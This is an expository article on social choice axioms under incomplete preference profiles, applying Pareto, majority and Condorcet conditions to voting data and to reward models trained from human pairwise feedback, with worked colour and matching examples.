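# Social choice axioms under incomplete preference profiles

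## Preference profiles, four axioms and what "well defined" means

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Researchers usually judge a voting rule by stating an axiom, a property that a fair rule should have, and then either proving that the rule satisfies it or finding an election in which it does not. Most of these axioms come from a setting in which every voter ranks every candidate, but real data are rarely that complete. A voter with a long ballot may rank a few favourites and stop, and people who compare the outputs of language models each see only a few pairs. A missing comparison can mean several things, including that the voter is indifferent or was never asked. Some axioms still apply to such data, while others lose their meaning or become impossible for any result to satisfy.

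### Voters, rankings and rules

A candidate is one of the things to rank, such as a politician or a language model's response to a prompt. A voter is anyone whose preferences go into the result, such as a person who labels those responses. A ranking lists all the candidates from best to worst without ties, and a ≻ b means that a is ranked above b. A preference profile lists all voters' stated preferences. It is complete if every voter ranks every candidate, and incomplete if any voter leaves a pair of candidates unranked.

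An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one ranking. Much of the classical literature instead uses rules that return a single winner. A model that scores responses returns a number for each candidate. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) converts these numbers into a ranking by sorting the candidates from highest to lowest.

Let w(a ≻ b) be the share of voters who prefer a to b. In a complete profile, every voter prefers one of the two alternatives to the other, so w(a ≻ b) + w(b ≻ a) = 1, and a beats b exactly when w(a ≻ b) is more than one half. Several of the arguments below depend on the two shares summing to 1.

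One small profile will serve throughout. It comes from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, where five people rank three colours:

- two voters rank red ≻ green ≻ blue
- three voters rank blue ≻ red ≻ green

Three pairs and five voters make fifteen pairwise opinions. Blue beats red 3–2, blue beats green 3–2, and red beats green 5–0.

### The four axioms on complete profiles

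*Pareto optimality*, the least controversial of the four axioms, requires the result to rank a above b if all voters prefer a to b. In the colour profile it applies only to red and green, because all five voters put red above green but disagree about both pairs that include blue. The axiom therefore excludes the three rankings with green above red and allows the other three.

*Majority consistency* requires that a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters come first in the result. Three of the five voters rank blue first, so blue is the majority winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues set the threshold at "at least half", but with an even number of voters this can produce two majority winners, which cannot both come first. This happens, for example, when there are only two voters and they have different favourites. Requiring "more than half" avoids the problem, and with five voters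 the two thresholds are equivalent.

*Pairwise majority consistency* requires the whole resulting ranking to agree with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists. Here that ranking is blue ≻ red ≻ green. A profile has at most one such ranking, because two different rankings disagree on at least one pair, and only one side of that pair can have a majority. Some profiles have none. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the standard example of three voters who rank red ≻ blue ≻ green, green ≻ red ≻ blue and blue ≻ green ≻ red. Red beats blue 2–1, blue beats green 2–1 and green beats red 2–1. This is a majority cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three results. A tied pair also rules out such a ranking, because neither side has a majority.

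*Condorcet consistency* depends on only part of that information. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority vote. The axiom requires that this candidate, if there is one, comes first in the result. Blue wins both of its pairwise votes, so it is the Condorcet winner as well as the majority winner.

With three candidates there are only six possible results, and it is easy to check each of them against the colour profile.

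| Result | Pareto optimality | Majority consistency | Pairwise majority consistency | Condorcet consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue, red, green | met | met | met | met |
| blue, green, red | broken | met | broken | met |
| red, blue, green | met | broken | broken | broken |
| red, green, blue | met | broken | broken | broken |
| green, blue, red | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| green, red, blue | broken | broken | broken | broken |

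The columns for majority consistency and Condorcet consistency are identical because blue is both the majority winner and the Condorcet winner. On complete profiles, every majority winner is a Condorcet winner. If more than half the voters rank a first, they all prefer a to every other candidate, so a wins more than half the votes in each of its contests. A rule that always puts Condorcet winners first therefore always puts majority winners first, so Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency. The argument uses completeness twice, to ensure that a voter with a favourite has an opinion on every pair that includes the favourite and that the electorate is the same size in every contest.

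Not every Condorcet winner is a majority winner. Suppose three voters rank green ≻ blue ≻ red, red ≻ blue ≻ green and blue ≻ red ≻ green. Blue is a Condorcet winner because it beats each rival 2–1, but there is no majority winner because each colour is ranked first by only one voter.

Neither Condorcet consistency nor pairwise majority consistency implies the other. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes Condorcet consistency as a weaker version of pairwise majority consistency. That is right in one respect, since when a pairwise majority ranking exists, the candidate at its top is the Condorcet winner. But such a ranking exists less often than a Condorcet winner does. Suppose blue beats three other colours and those three form a cycle among themselves. No ranking agrees with every majority, so a rule could put blue last without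 breaking pairwise majority consistency, while Condorcet consistency still requires blue on top. The paper proves a version of this. Its first method for fitting scores drops every majority constraint if the profile contains a cycle, and the paper shows that this method satisfies pairwise majority consistency but need not satisfy Condorcet consistency. The second row of the table shows that Condorcet consistency does not imply pairwise majority consistency either, because the ranking blue, green, red has the right winner but the wrong order below it.

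Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency never conflict on a complete profile. A unanimous electorate is also a majority, so the pairwise majority ranking, when it exists, respects every unanimous pairwise preference, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* points out.

### Defined, satisfiable, satisfied

When someone reports that an axiom "fails" on a dataset, they can mean one of three things. The axiom may not be *defined*, because one of its terms refers to nothing in the data. It may be defined but not *satisfiable*, because no ranking could meet it. Or it may be satisfiable but not *satisfied* by the rule in use, because the rule returns a ranking that doesn't meet it. These problems call for different remedies.

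On complete profiles, every term in the four axioms is defined, because each ballot has a top candidate and each pair of candidates divides the whole electorate in two. An axiom can still be vacuous, which is easy to confuse with undefined. The three-voter cycle above has no Condorcet winner, so the condition in Condorcet consistency is false and every ranking satisfies the axiom. By contrast, if a voter has ranked only a above b and c above d, whether that voter counts towards a majority of first places is undefined until someone chooses a convention.

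Nasipuri and colleagues describe pairwise majority consistency in two conflicting ways. Their formal definition requires that the majorities contain no cycle and that the scores agree with every majority. Taken literally, this means that every set of scores violates the axiom on a cyclic profile. Right after the definition, however, they call the axiom "vacuous" in that case, which means that every set of scores satisfies it. Their result about their first method only makes sense on this second reading. The second reading is also the standard one, and it is better because it does not count disagreement among voters as a defect of the rule.

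Satisfiability is also easy on complete profiles. Any one voter's ranking satisfies Pareto optimality, because it agrees with every pairwise preference that all voters share. This guarantee fails when the data are a pool of separate comparisons. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia considered a dataset in which a beats b a hundred times, b beats c once and c beats a once. No comparison goes the other way, so all three results are undisputed, but they form a cycle and no ranking can respect them all. They concluded that a Pareto condition based on undisputed pairs was too restrictive and replaced it with another.

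An axiom can also become unsatisfiable because the output is restricted rather than because the data conflict. Many theoretical papers assume that a candidate's score is a linear function of some measured features. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three candidates that have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, so it cannot produce the other four rankings. If red has the value 0, green 1 and blue 2, the only available rankings are red > green > blue and blue > green > red. By the table, the first meets Pareto optimality but breaks majority consistency, and the second does the reverse, so a linear score can satisfy either axiom but not both.

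Ge and colleagues avoid some of this by defining pairwise majority consistency to apply only if the pairwise majority ranking is feasible, meaning that some linear score produces it. With the colours on a line, the ranking blue, red, green is not feasible, so their axiom is trivially satisfied, while the unqualified axiom cannot be satisfied. They also assume that every voter's own ranking is feasible. That assumption would rule out this arrangement of the colours, since three of the five voters hold the ranking blue, red, green.

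Two classical rules rank the candidates in this profile differently. The Borda rule ranks candidates by their total votes over all pairwise comparisons. Red gets 2 votes against blue and 5 against green, for a total of 7; blue gets 3 and 3, for 6; and green gets 2 and 0, for 2. The result is red, blue, green, which shows that the Borda rule violates majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. The Copeland rule ranks candidates by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. Blue wins two, red one and green none, so the result is blue, red, green, which meets all four axioms.

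An axiom covers every profile a rule might receive, so a single profile can show that a rule violates the axiom but not that it satisfies it. The Borda rule met Pareto optimality in the colours example, but proving that it does so on all complete profiles takes a separate argument. If every voter ranks a above b, then each vote that b wins against a third candidate is matched by a vote for a against the same candidate, and a also wins every vote against b. So a has the higher total. Nasipuri and colleagues state their axioms as conditions on one set of scores and one profile. This is convenient for auditing a fitted model, but passing on one dataset doesn't guarantee passing on another.

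### Human feedback and the one-label condition

Developers of language models aggregate preferences on a large scale, usually without calling it that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers see a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, to these choices, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Some labellers rank a longer list, which the developer splits into pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

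The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Fitting means choosing the scores r under which the recorded labels are most probable. Equivalently, it means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, a sum with one term for each label, where y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ the other one:

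$$L(r) = \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

A label adds about 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, about 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Minimizing the total loss can therefore leave a small penalty on a close pair in order to reduce the penalty on a lopsided one.

Sorting the responses by score turns the comparisons into a ranking, so it is an aggregation rule. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that reward modelling is a form of preference aggregation whenever labellers truly disagree, whether or not the developer intended it to be. Fitting the model to all fifteen opinions in the colour profile, with blue's score fixed at 0, gives red a score of about 0.31 and green about −1.24. Red ranks above blue, despite losing to it 3–2,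 because red beats green 5–0. This is the Borda order, and Halpern and colleagues give the general theorem for the idealised case where the developer knows the population's preference on every pair and each response can take any score. So a reward model fitted to this complete profile breaks three of the four axioms.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that a second label on each comparison would roughly double the cost of annotation, and they base their analysis on the cheaper practice of collecting one. Under their assumption, the one-label condition, exactly one voter compares each pair of candidates, and different pairs may go to different voters. They also allow a single labeller's comparisons to form a cycle. For the three colours, the condition requires three labels instead of fifteen. Coverage, the share of candidate pairs that at least one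 voter has compared, is then 100 per cent. Yet the profile is incomplete unless one person did all the labelling, and the recorded share for a over b is always 0 or 1.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that, under the one-label condition, the reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, but not Pareto optimality or majority consistency.

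Xiao and colleagues offer the positive half as an explanation of why reward models work well in practice despite the known violations. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) restates it, with its condition, as an established result. The negative half rests on several grounds. On Pareto optimality, Xiao and colleagues write that the axiom cannot in general be satisfied when individual preferences may be cyclic, and also that the reward model violates it. On majority consistency, they write that the notion of a majority winner becomes "ill-defined". If they are right, the reward model does not violate majority consistency under the one-label condition, because the axiom does not apply there.

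## Decide what a missing comparison means

A voter's ballot may leave a pair of candidates unranked for at least four reasons: nobody asked about the pair, the voter likes both equally, the voter cannot compare them, or the voter ranked some favourites and stopped, meaning to place all the others below. The raw record often looks the same in every case. But each reading turns the profile into a different mathematical object with different vote totals, and those totals determine whether any candidate has a majority. Researchers therefore have to choose a reading before they test any axiom.

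### Four readings of a gap

Most gaps in human feedback exist because nobody asked about those pairs. A labeller who saw a few dozen pairs of responses would probably have had views on others too. The usual way to represent such a voter is as a set of completions, which are full rankings that agree with everything the voter has stated. If a voter has stated only blue ≻ red, there are three completions, with green first, in the middle or last. With ten candidates and one stated comparison, there are 1,814,400. *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2006) uses a broader definition of completion, in which a missing pair can also turn out to be tied or incomparable. It calls a candidate a possible winner if it wins in at least one completion and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them. The usual approach suits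 sparse data, but it assumes that the voter already has a full ranking.

Other missing comparisons are ties. For example, a labeller has no reason to prefer either of two responses that differ only in punctuation. A weak order can represent these ties, and *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) defines it as a transitive and complete relation. Completeness means that a ≽ b or b ≽ a holds for every pair, where a ≽ b means "a is at least as good as b". If only a ≽ b holds, the voter strictly prefers a. If both hold, the voter is indifferent, written a ~ b.

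Two candidates are incomparable for a voter who neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, give the example of an 80-square-metre flat for €100,000 and a 50-square-metre flat for €60,000. Someone who wants a large, cheap flat may be unable to rank them. Terzopoulou (2021), in *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions*, generalises this: a voter prefers a to b if a is better on every criterion, is indifferent if they are equal on every criterion, and finds them incomparable if each is better on some. Such preferences can be modelled as a partial order, a strict preference that is transitive but may leave pairs unranked. Partial orders suit data in which values conflict, such as a choice between a more candid response and a kinder one. Heitzig, in *Social Choice Under Incomplete,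 Cyclic Preferences*, notes that any partial order on m candidates is the set of comparisons on which some m or fewer full rankings all agree. A voter who weighs enough criteria can therefore have any pattern of gaps that transitivity permits.

A data file that stores only strict preferences cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability, but indifference is transitive and incomparability is not. Suppose a third flat, also of 80 square metres, costs €105,000. It is as hard to compare with the small flat as the €100,000 flat was, but it is worse than the €100,000 flat because it costs more for the same space. If "cannot compare" meant "equally good", all three flats would have to be equally good.

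The same property limits how many missing comparisons can be ties. If a voter ranks blue above red and leaves out green, at most one of the two missing pairs can be a tie, because if green were tied with both, blue and red would be tied too. A survey can distinguish ties from indecision by using Heitzig's question, whether x is at least as desirable as y, in both directions for each pair. Two yeses mean the voter is indifferent, and two noes mean the voter is undecided.

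People can also be undecided because they lack information, rather than because their values conflict. *Arrovian juntas* interprets incomparability this way, as a comparison that the available information leaves open. More information could then settle the comparison, whereas someone torn between size and price may already know everything about both flats.

The remaining case is the truncated ballot, on which a voter ranks some favourites and stops. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) and *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) both represent it as a top-truncated order, in which the unranked candidates are tied with one another and below all the ranked ones. People who rank their favourites usually start at the top, which supports this reading, but it is still a strong assumption. In the 2015 paper's own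 example, a voter likes one candidate and has "no opinion" on the other two, which are then coded as tied for last place.

Some ballots are truncated because they limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Minneapolis, for example, allows at most three, so a voter may have a fourth choice but no room to list it. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) treats such a ballot as the top part of a complete ranking. If a voter ranks two of ten candidates, the ballot has 40,320 possible completions. The paper also considers two versions of the Borda rule for truncated ballots. In the same example, both give the ranked candidates 9 and 8 points, but one gives each unranked candidate 3.5 points, the average of the remaining scores, and the other gives them zero.

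### When transitivity can fill a gap

Suppose a voter has stated a ≻ b and b ≻ c but nothing about a and c. If the gap exists because nobody asked, an analyst can add a ≻ c, since every completion contains it. A partial order also contains it, because partial orders are transitive by definition. In their 2006 paper, Pini and colleagues use this to ask fewer questions. The interviewer skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers and, if the answers conflict, shows the voter three candidates on which they conflict.

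Inferring a missing comparison by transitivity fails when a voter's comparisons rest on different grounds. Terzopoulou imagines a traveller who prefers a seaside hotel to a city hotel in summer, and the city hotel to a mountain hotel in winter. The traveller would never visit the seaside in winter or the mountains in summer, so ranking the seaside hotel above the mountain one makes no sense. Terzopoulou and Endriss give a similar example in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, where someone prefers the New York Times to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends. They therefore represent a ballot as an acyclic set of ordered pairs that need not be transitive.

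Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, do assume transitivity, and they change the example to fit. Their user posts videos on all three platforms and prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok. A reasonable test for real data is also whether the voter applied the same standard to both comparisons. If so, the third comparison follows.

Transitivity also applies only within one person's preferences. If one labeller prefers a to b and another prefers b to c, neither has expressed a preference between a and c. This is the usual situation under the one-label condition, and chaining different labellers' labels together would attribute preferences to people who may not hold them.

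Labels can also contradict transitivity. Someone who has chosen a over b, b over c and c over a has no completion, and no partial order contains all three choices. Only a plain set of comparisons, which may be incomplete and cyclic, can represent them. Like Xiao and colleagues, Heitzig allows for such voters, reasoning that a rule that uses only the vote counts on each pair can process a cycle, although Pareto conditions need more care.

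### The same ballots under each reading

In the colour profile from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two voters rank red ≻ green ≻ blue and one ranks blue ≻ red ≻ green, as before, but the other two now state only blue ≻ red. Blue still beats red 3–2, but the totals for the two pairs that include green depend on why those two voters left it out.

| Why green is missing | The two short ballots become | Blue–green | Red–green |
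|---|---|---|---|
| nobody asked | one of three full rankings each | anywhere from 1–4 to 3–2 | anywhere from 3–2 to 5–0 |
| indifferent between blue and green | blue ~ green, both above red | 1–2, two ties | 3–2 |
| indifferent between red and green | blue above red ~ green | 3–2 | 3–0, two ties |
| incomparable with both | blue ≻ red only | 1–2, two undecided | 3–0, two undecided |
| truncated | blue ≻ red ≻ green | 3–2 | 5–0 |

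Red beats green in every row because three of the five voters rank red above green. The result between blue and green depends on what the other two voters' missing comparisons mean. Blue wins if their ballots are truncated, the result is open if nobody asked them for the comparison, and green leads 2–1 if they find green incomparable with the rest.

Whether a 2–1 lead is a majority depends on which voters are counted. Heitzig distinguishes majorities of all voters, of voters who are not undecided, and of voters with a strict preference. Green has two votes out of five among all voters, which is not a majority, and two out of three among those with a strict preference, which is. Among voters who are not undecided, the result depends on how the other two voters' missing comparisons are interpreted. If those voters are indifferent, they have reached a view and are counted, so green has two out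 of five. If they are undecided, they are not counted, and green has two out of three. Heitzig treats them differently because an indifferent voter is asking the group not to distinguish between the two options, while an undecided voter may be leaving the matter to people who know or care more.

The observed majority, which counts only voters who compared the pair, also gives green 2–1. The three observed majorities are then blue over red, red over green and green over blue, which form a cycle. The complete profile had no majority cycle, so two voters leaving out one colour was enough to create this one.

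Short ballots also raise the question of how much each comparison should count. Terzopoulou and Endriss choose the ranking that agrees with the greatest total weight of stated comparisons, and they compare two ways of setting the weights. If every comparison counts 1, blue ≻ red ≻ green and red ≻ green ≻ blue tie in this example with 7 each. If every voter has a total weight of 1 to spread over their comparisons, the two voters with short ballots put all their weight on blue over red, and blue ≻ red ≻ green wins with about 3.67 against 2.33.

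Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that equal weight per comparison is the only scheme of this kind that always follows the majority on two candidates whom no voter compares with anyone else. Equal weight per voter is the only one that gives the same result when several voters who have each stated one comparison, all different and mutually compatible, all submit the combined list instead. In human feedback, equal weight per comparison gives more say to people who label more.

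### What the main models assume

Researchers who work on partial orders disagree about whether a missing comparison hides a preference. The 2006 paper by Pini and colleagues allows for both cases, using "incompleteness" for preferences that the analyst has not finished collecting and "incomparability" for pairs that the voter cannot rank. Terzopoulou works with preferences as reported, even when more information could supply a missing comparison, and objects that much earlier work treats incompleteness as an inconvenience to be removed by completing the preferences. Terzopoulou and Endriss accept completions when voters have complete preferences that the analyst only partly knows, but their own model is for preferences that are themselves incomplete. Endriss and Fioravanti likewise assume that a voter who leaves a pair unranked does not wish to compare it, and they use this model to extend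 plurality voting to partial orders.

In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini and colleagues allow gaps in the result as well as in the ballots, which matters for Arrow's theorem. The theorem shows that when preferences over three or more candidates are complete, no rule can respect unanimous preferences, decide each pair only from voters' views on that pair, and avoid a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the result always follows. If the result may have gaps, a simple rule can meet all three conditions by ranking a pair only when all voters agree and leaving every other pair incomparable.

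But Pini and colleagues prove that this escape fails if the candidates at the top of the result, or those at the bottom, must all be tied. Some voter then has strict preferences that the result never reverses. A full ranking meets this condition because it has a single candidate at the top, and a voter whose strict preferences a full ranking never reverses is a dictator in the ordinary sense. So allowing incomplete ballots does not avoid Arrow's theorem if the rule must still return a full ranking.

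### Interfaces that hide gaps

Many labelling interfaces make labellers pick one of two responses, even when they like both equally or cannot compare them, and the file then shows a strict preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this forced choice with a question that lets raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In its model, the recorded share of raters choosing each answer depends on which answers they find reasonable, the mistakes they make, and how they pick when more than one answer seems reasonable. How much each of these contributed can't be worked out from the recorded shares alone.

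Suppose 35 labellers out of 100 prefer a, 25 prefer b and 40 have no preference. If the 40 split evenly, the record shows a ahead by 55 to 45. If 30 of them pick b because it is longer, the record shows b ahead by 55 to 45, although more people prefer a. Both records look complete, even though 40 labellers had no preference. Software that resolves ties has a similar effect. Random tie-breaking pulls the expected shares towards one half, and a rule that always favours the response listed first pulls them towards that response. The problem is worse with one label per pair, because a coin toss and a firm conviction are both recorded as 1–0.

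Guerdan and colleagues tested how this affects evaluations in which a language model replaces human raters, using five commercial models to rate the toxicity of comments. The model that scored best on the usual measure, agreement with forced-choice labels, performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. For yes-or-no questions, they propose adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. For pairwise labels, the equivalent is a tie button, ideally with a separate one for "cannot compare".

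### Labels without a settled preference

A forced label may also come from someone with no view at all. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for non-attitudes before aggregating. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, but which still carry some information about their values.

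Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. Forty-four of those cases involved exactly the same text, and they classified 25 of the 44, or 57 per cent, as non-attitudes. One person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so the 57 per cent is not an estimate of the share of all labels that are non-attitudes.

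PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, reports a headline inconsistency rate of 36 per cent. That seems too high, since more than half of the ratings behind it concern pairs of prompts classed in the paper as unequally harmful. For pairs with equivalent meaning, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30.

Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Some of this difference could be a ceiling effect, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The results also come from scores rather than pairwise choices, and Ghafouri and colleagues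 grant that choices between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably rest on stable preferences.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifty people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page did not show the two responses side by side, and some explanations still matched the response the person had originally picked. Weak preferences, or poor memory for unfamiliar text, would produce much the same result.

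Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to reveal unstable labels. When Wu randomly reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Showing some labellers the same pair twice is a more direct check, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and keeping constructed preferences but interpreting them cautiously. Excluding a label creates a new gap in the profile. It would be wrong to represent that gap as a set of completions, because that would restore a preference the labeller never had.

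## Test Pareto optimality

The condition "all voters prefer a to b" has only one meaning on a complete profile. If the profile is incomplete, some voters may have stated nothing about a and b, and the axiom changes depending on how the analyst treats those voters.

### Three versions for incomplete profiles

- *All-voter version*: if every voter states a ≻ b, the result ranks a above b.
- *Observed version*: if at least one voter has compared a and b, and everyone who has compared them states a ≻ b, the result ranks a above b.
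- *No-objection version*: if at least one voter states a ≻ b and nobody states b ≻ a, the result ranks a above b.

A voter who reports a tie has compared the pair, unlike a voter who is undecided or was not asked. The three versions are equivalent on complete profiles without ties. On other profiles, the no-objection version covers every pair that the observed version covers, and the observed version covers every pair that the all-voter version covers. The observed and no-objection versions differ only on pairs where someone reports a tie, so they are equivalent on forced-choice data.

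Papers do not always say which version they mean. Pini and colleagues introduce unanimity as a condition on "all agents expressing their preferences", which sounds like the observed version, but their formal definition covers every agent. Xiao and colleagues use the observed version, because their definition covers only the comparisons that exist.

The choice matters in the colour profile with two short ballots, where three voters rank red above green and the other two state only blue ≻ red. Voters disagree about both pairs that include blue, so the axiom can only apply to red and green.

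| Why green is missing | All-voter | Observed | No-objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody asked, or incomparable with both | no requirement | red above green | red above green |
| indifferent between red and green | no requirement | no requirement | red above green |
| indifferent between blue and green | no requirement | no requirement | no requirement |
| truncated | red above green | red above green | red above green |

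### The all-voter version is always satisfiable

When voters' preferences are partial orders, the preferences they all share also form a partial order. If every voter states a ≻ b and b ≻ c, transitivity gives every voter a ≻ c. The shared preferences cannot contain a cycle, because the same cycle would appear on every ballot. An analyst can find a ranking that satisfies the axiom by completing any one voter's ballot.

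This argument requires only one voter whose preferences contain no cycle. Heitzig, who allows voters to have cyclic preferences, likewise notes that a Pareto condition can work only if at least one individual's preferences are minimally rational.

The drawback is that one missing comparison removes the requirement. If 99 voters out of 100 state a ≻ b and the last has never seen the pair, the result may rank b above a. Similarly, under the rule that Pini and colleagues use to avoid Arrow's theorem, a and b are incomparable in the result if even one voter does not state a ≻ b. Human feedback rarely includes a pair that every labeller has seen. Under the one-label condition with two or more labellers, it never does, so every ranking satisfies the all-voter version.

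The all-voter version is weak, but it can still be the right axiom if the gaps exist because nobody asked. In that case it covers exactly the pairs on which voters agree in every completion of the profile. A voter who has not ranked a and b has at least one completion that ranks b above a, so requiring more, as the observed version does, means guessing what that voter would have said. If 60 per cent of a population prefers a to b, a single label from a random member favours b 40 per cent of the time, and three labels all favour b about 6 per cent of the time. In those cases the observed version requires the result to rank b above a, against the majority.

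### Consistent voters can produce a loop

Suppose three voters each compare one pair:

- voter 1 states only a ≻ b
- voter 2 states only b ≻ c
- voter 3 states only c ≻ a

Each ballot is consistent and has three completions. Everyone who compared a and b prefers a, everyone who compared b and c prefers b, and everyone who compared c and a prefers c. The observed and no-objection versions therefore require a above b, b above c and c above a, which no ranking can satisfy. The all-voter version requires nothing here.

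If these voters have full rankings in mind, they can be unanimous on at most one of the three pairs. For example, if all three put a above b and b above c, then voter 3 puts a above c, which contradicts voter 3's own ballot. So at least two of the three requirements come from treating a missing comparison as agreement.

The same loop appears in a proposal for blockchains, where several applications may have preferences over the order in which transactions run. In *Ordering by Unanimity*, Canidio (2026) proposes that if all the applications that interact with both of two transactions agree on their order, the transactions should run in that order. In the paper's example, three applications each interact with two of three transactions, and their preferences form a loop. Canidio attributes the problem to the electorate changing from pair to pair.

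Canidio also proves that every loop contains at least two transactions that more than one application has preferences about. The proof carries over to voters. If a loop had at most one candidate that several voters had compared with others, all its comparisons would come from the same voter, whose preferences would then be cyclic. So if a developer gives each labeller a separate batch of responses, and at most one response appears in more than one batch, consistent labellers will produce no loops. But this leaves most pairs of responses from different batches uncompared.

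Some loops disappear once the analyst fills in the preferences voters have implied. Suppose voter 1 states a ≻ b and b ≻ c, and voter 2 states c ≻ a. The recorded comparisons form a loop, but if voter 1 applied the same standard to both pairs, the analyst can add a ≻ c to voter 1's ballot. The voters then split 1–1 on a and c, and the ranking a, b, c meets the remaining requirements. Filling in can also create a loop, because an inferred preference may be the only one on its pair. The analyst should therefore fill in either every ballot or none before looking for loops.

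### The axiom under the one-label condition

Xiao and colleagues say the reward model fails to satisfy Pareto optimality under the one-label condition because of cyclic individual preferences. In their example, one labeller prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The fitted scores are all equal, so the model does not rank the first response above the second, even though the only label on that pair favours the first.

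This can happen without cyclic individuals. If three consistent labellers supply the same three labels, the loss and the scores are the same. Xiao and colleagues say earlier in the paper that the labels in such a loop may come from one labeller or from several. Because incompleteness alone is enough to cause the problem, screening out inconsistent labellers would not solve it. Asking each labeller for a ranking instead of separate pairs would solve it only if one person ranked all the responses to a prompt.

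Since each pair has exactly one label, every label is unanimous, and the observed version requires the result to agree with all of them. This is possible exactly when the labels contain no loop. In that case they form a single full ranking, which is also the pairwise majority ranking, and the reward model returns it by Xiao and colleagues' own theorem. The reward model thus satisfies the observed version on every one-label profile where any rule could. Their negative result is correct as a statement about all profiles, but it is equally true of any other rule, because some profiles make the axiom impossible to satisfy. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a different way of fitting scores. However, reward models restricted to linear scores can break Pareto optimality even on complete profiles.

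If labels are noisy, loops quickly become likely as the number of responses per prompt grows. If every label were an independent coin toss, a prompt with three responses would have a loop 25 per cent of the time, one with four responses 62.5 per cent and one with five about 88 per cent. Labellers who mostly agree about quality will produce far fewer loops.

### When every option is dominated

Gaps can cause this problem even when everyone has considered every option and has the same tastes. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) studies the assignment of objects to agents. The agents are the voters, and the candidates are the possible assignments, called matchings. Each agent cares only about the object they receive and prefers any object to none. One matching Pareto-dominates another if at least one agent prefers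 it and no agent prefers the other. A matching is Pareto-optimal if no other matching dominates it.

In their example there are three agents and three objects. All the agents prefer one particular object to another and have no preference between any other two. The objects could be a large, a medium and a small room, for people who can tell large from small but do not notice smaller differences. Here are three of the six ways to give everyone a room:

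| Matching | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | medium | small |
| B | medium | small | large |
| C | small | large | medium |

Moving from A to B gives person 3 the large room instead of the small one. The other two also change rooms, but neither has a preference between the old room and the new one, so B dominates A. Similarly, person 2 gains in moving from B to C, so C dominates B, and person 1 gains in moving from C to A, so A dominates C. The other three full matchings form a second loop of the same kind. Any matching that leaves someone without a room is also dominated, because there is a free room to give them. Therefore, no matching is Pareto-optimal.

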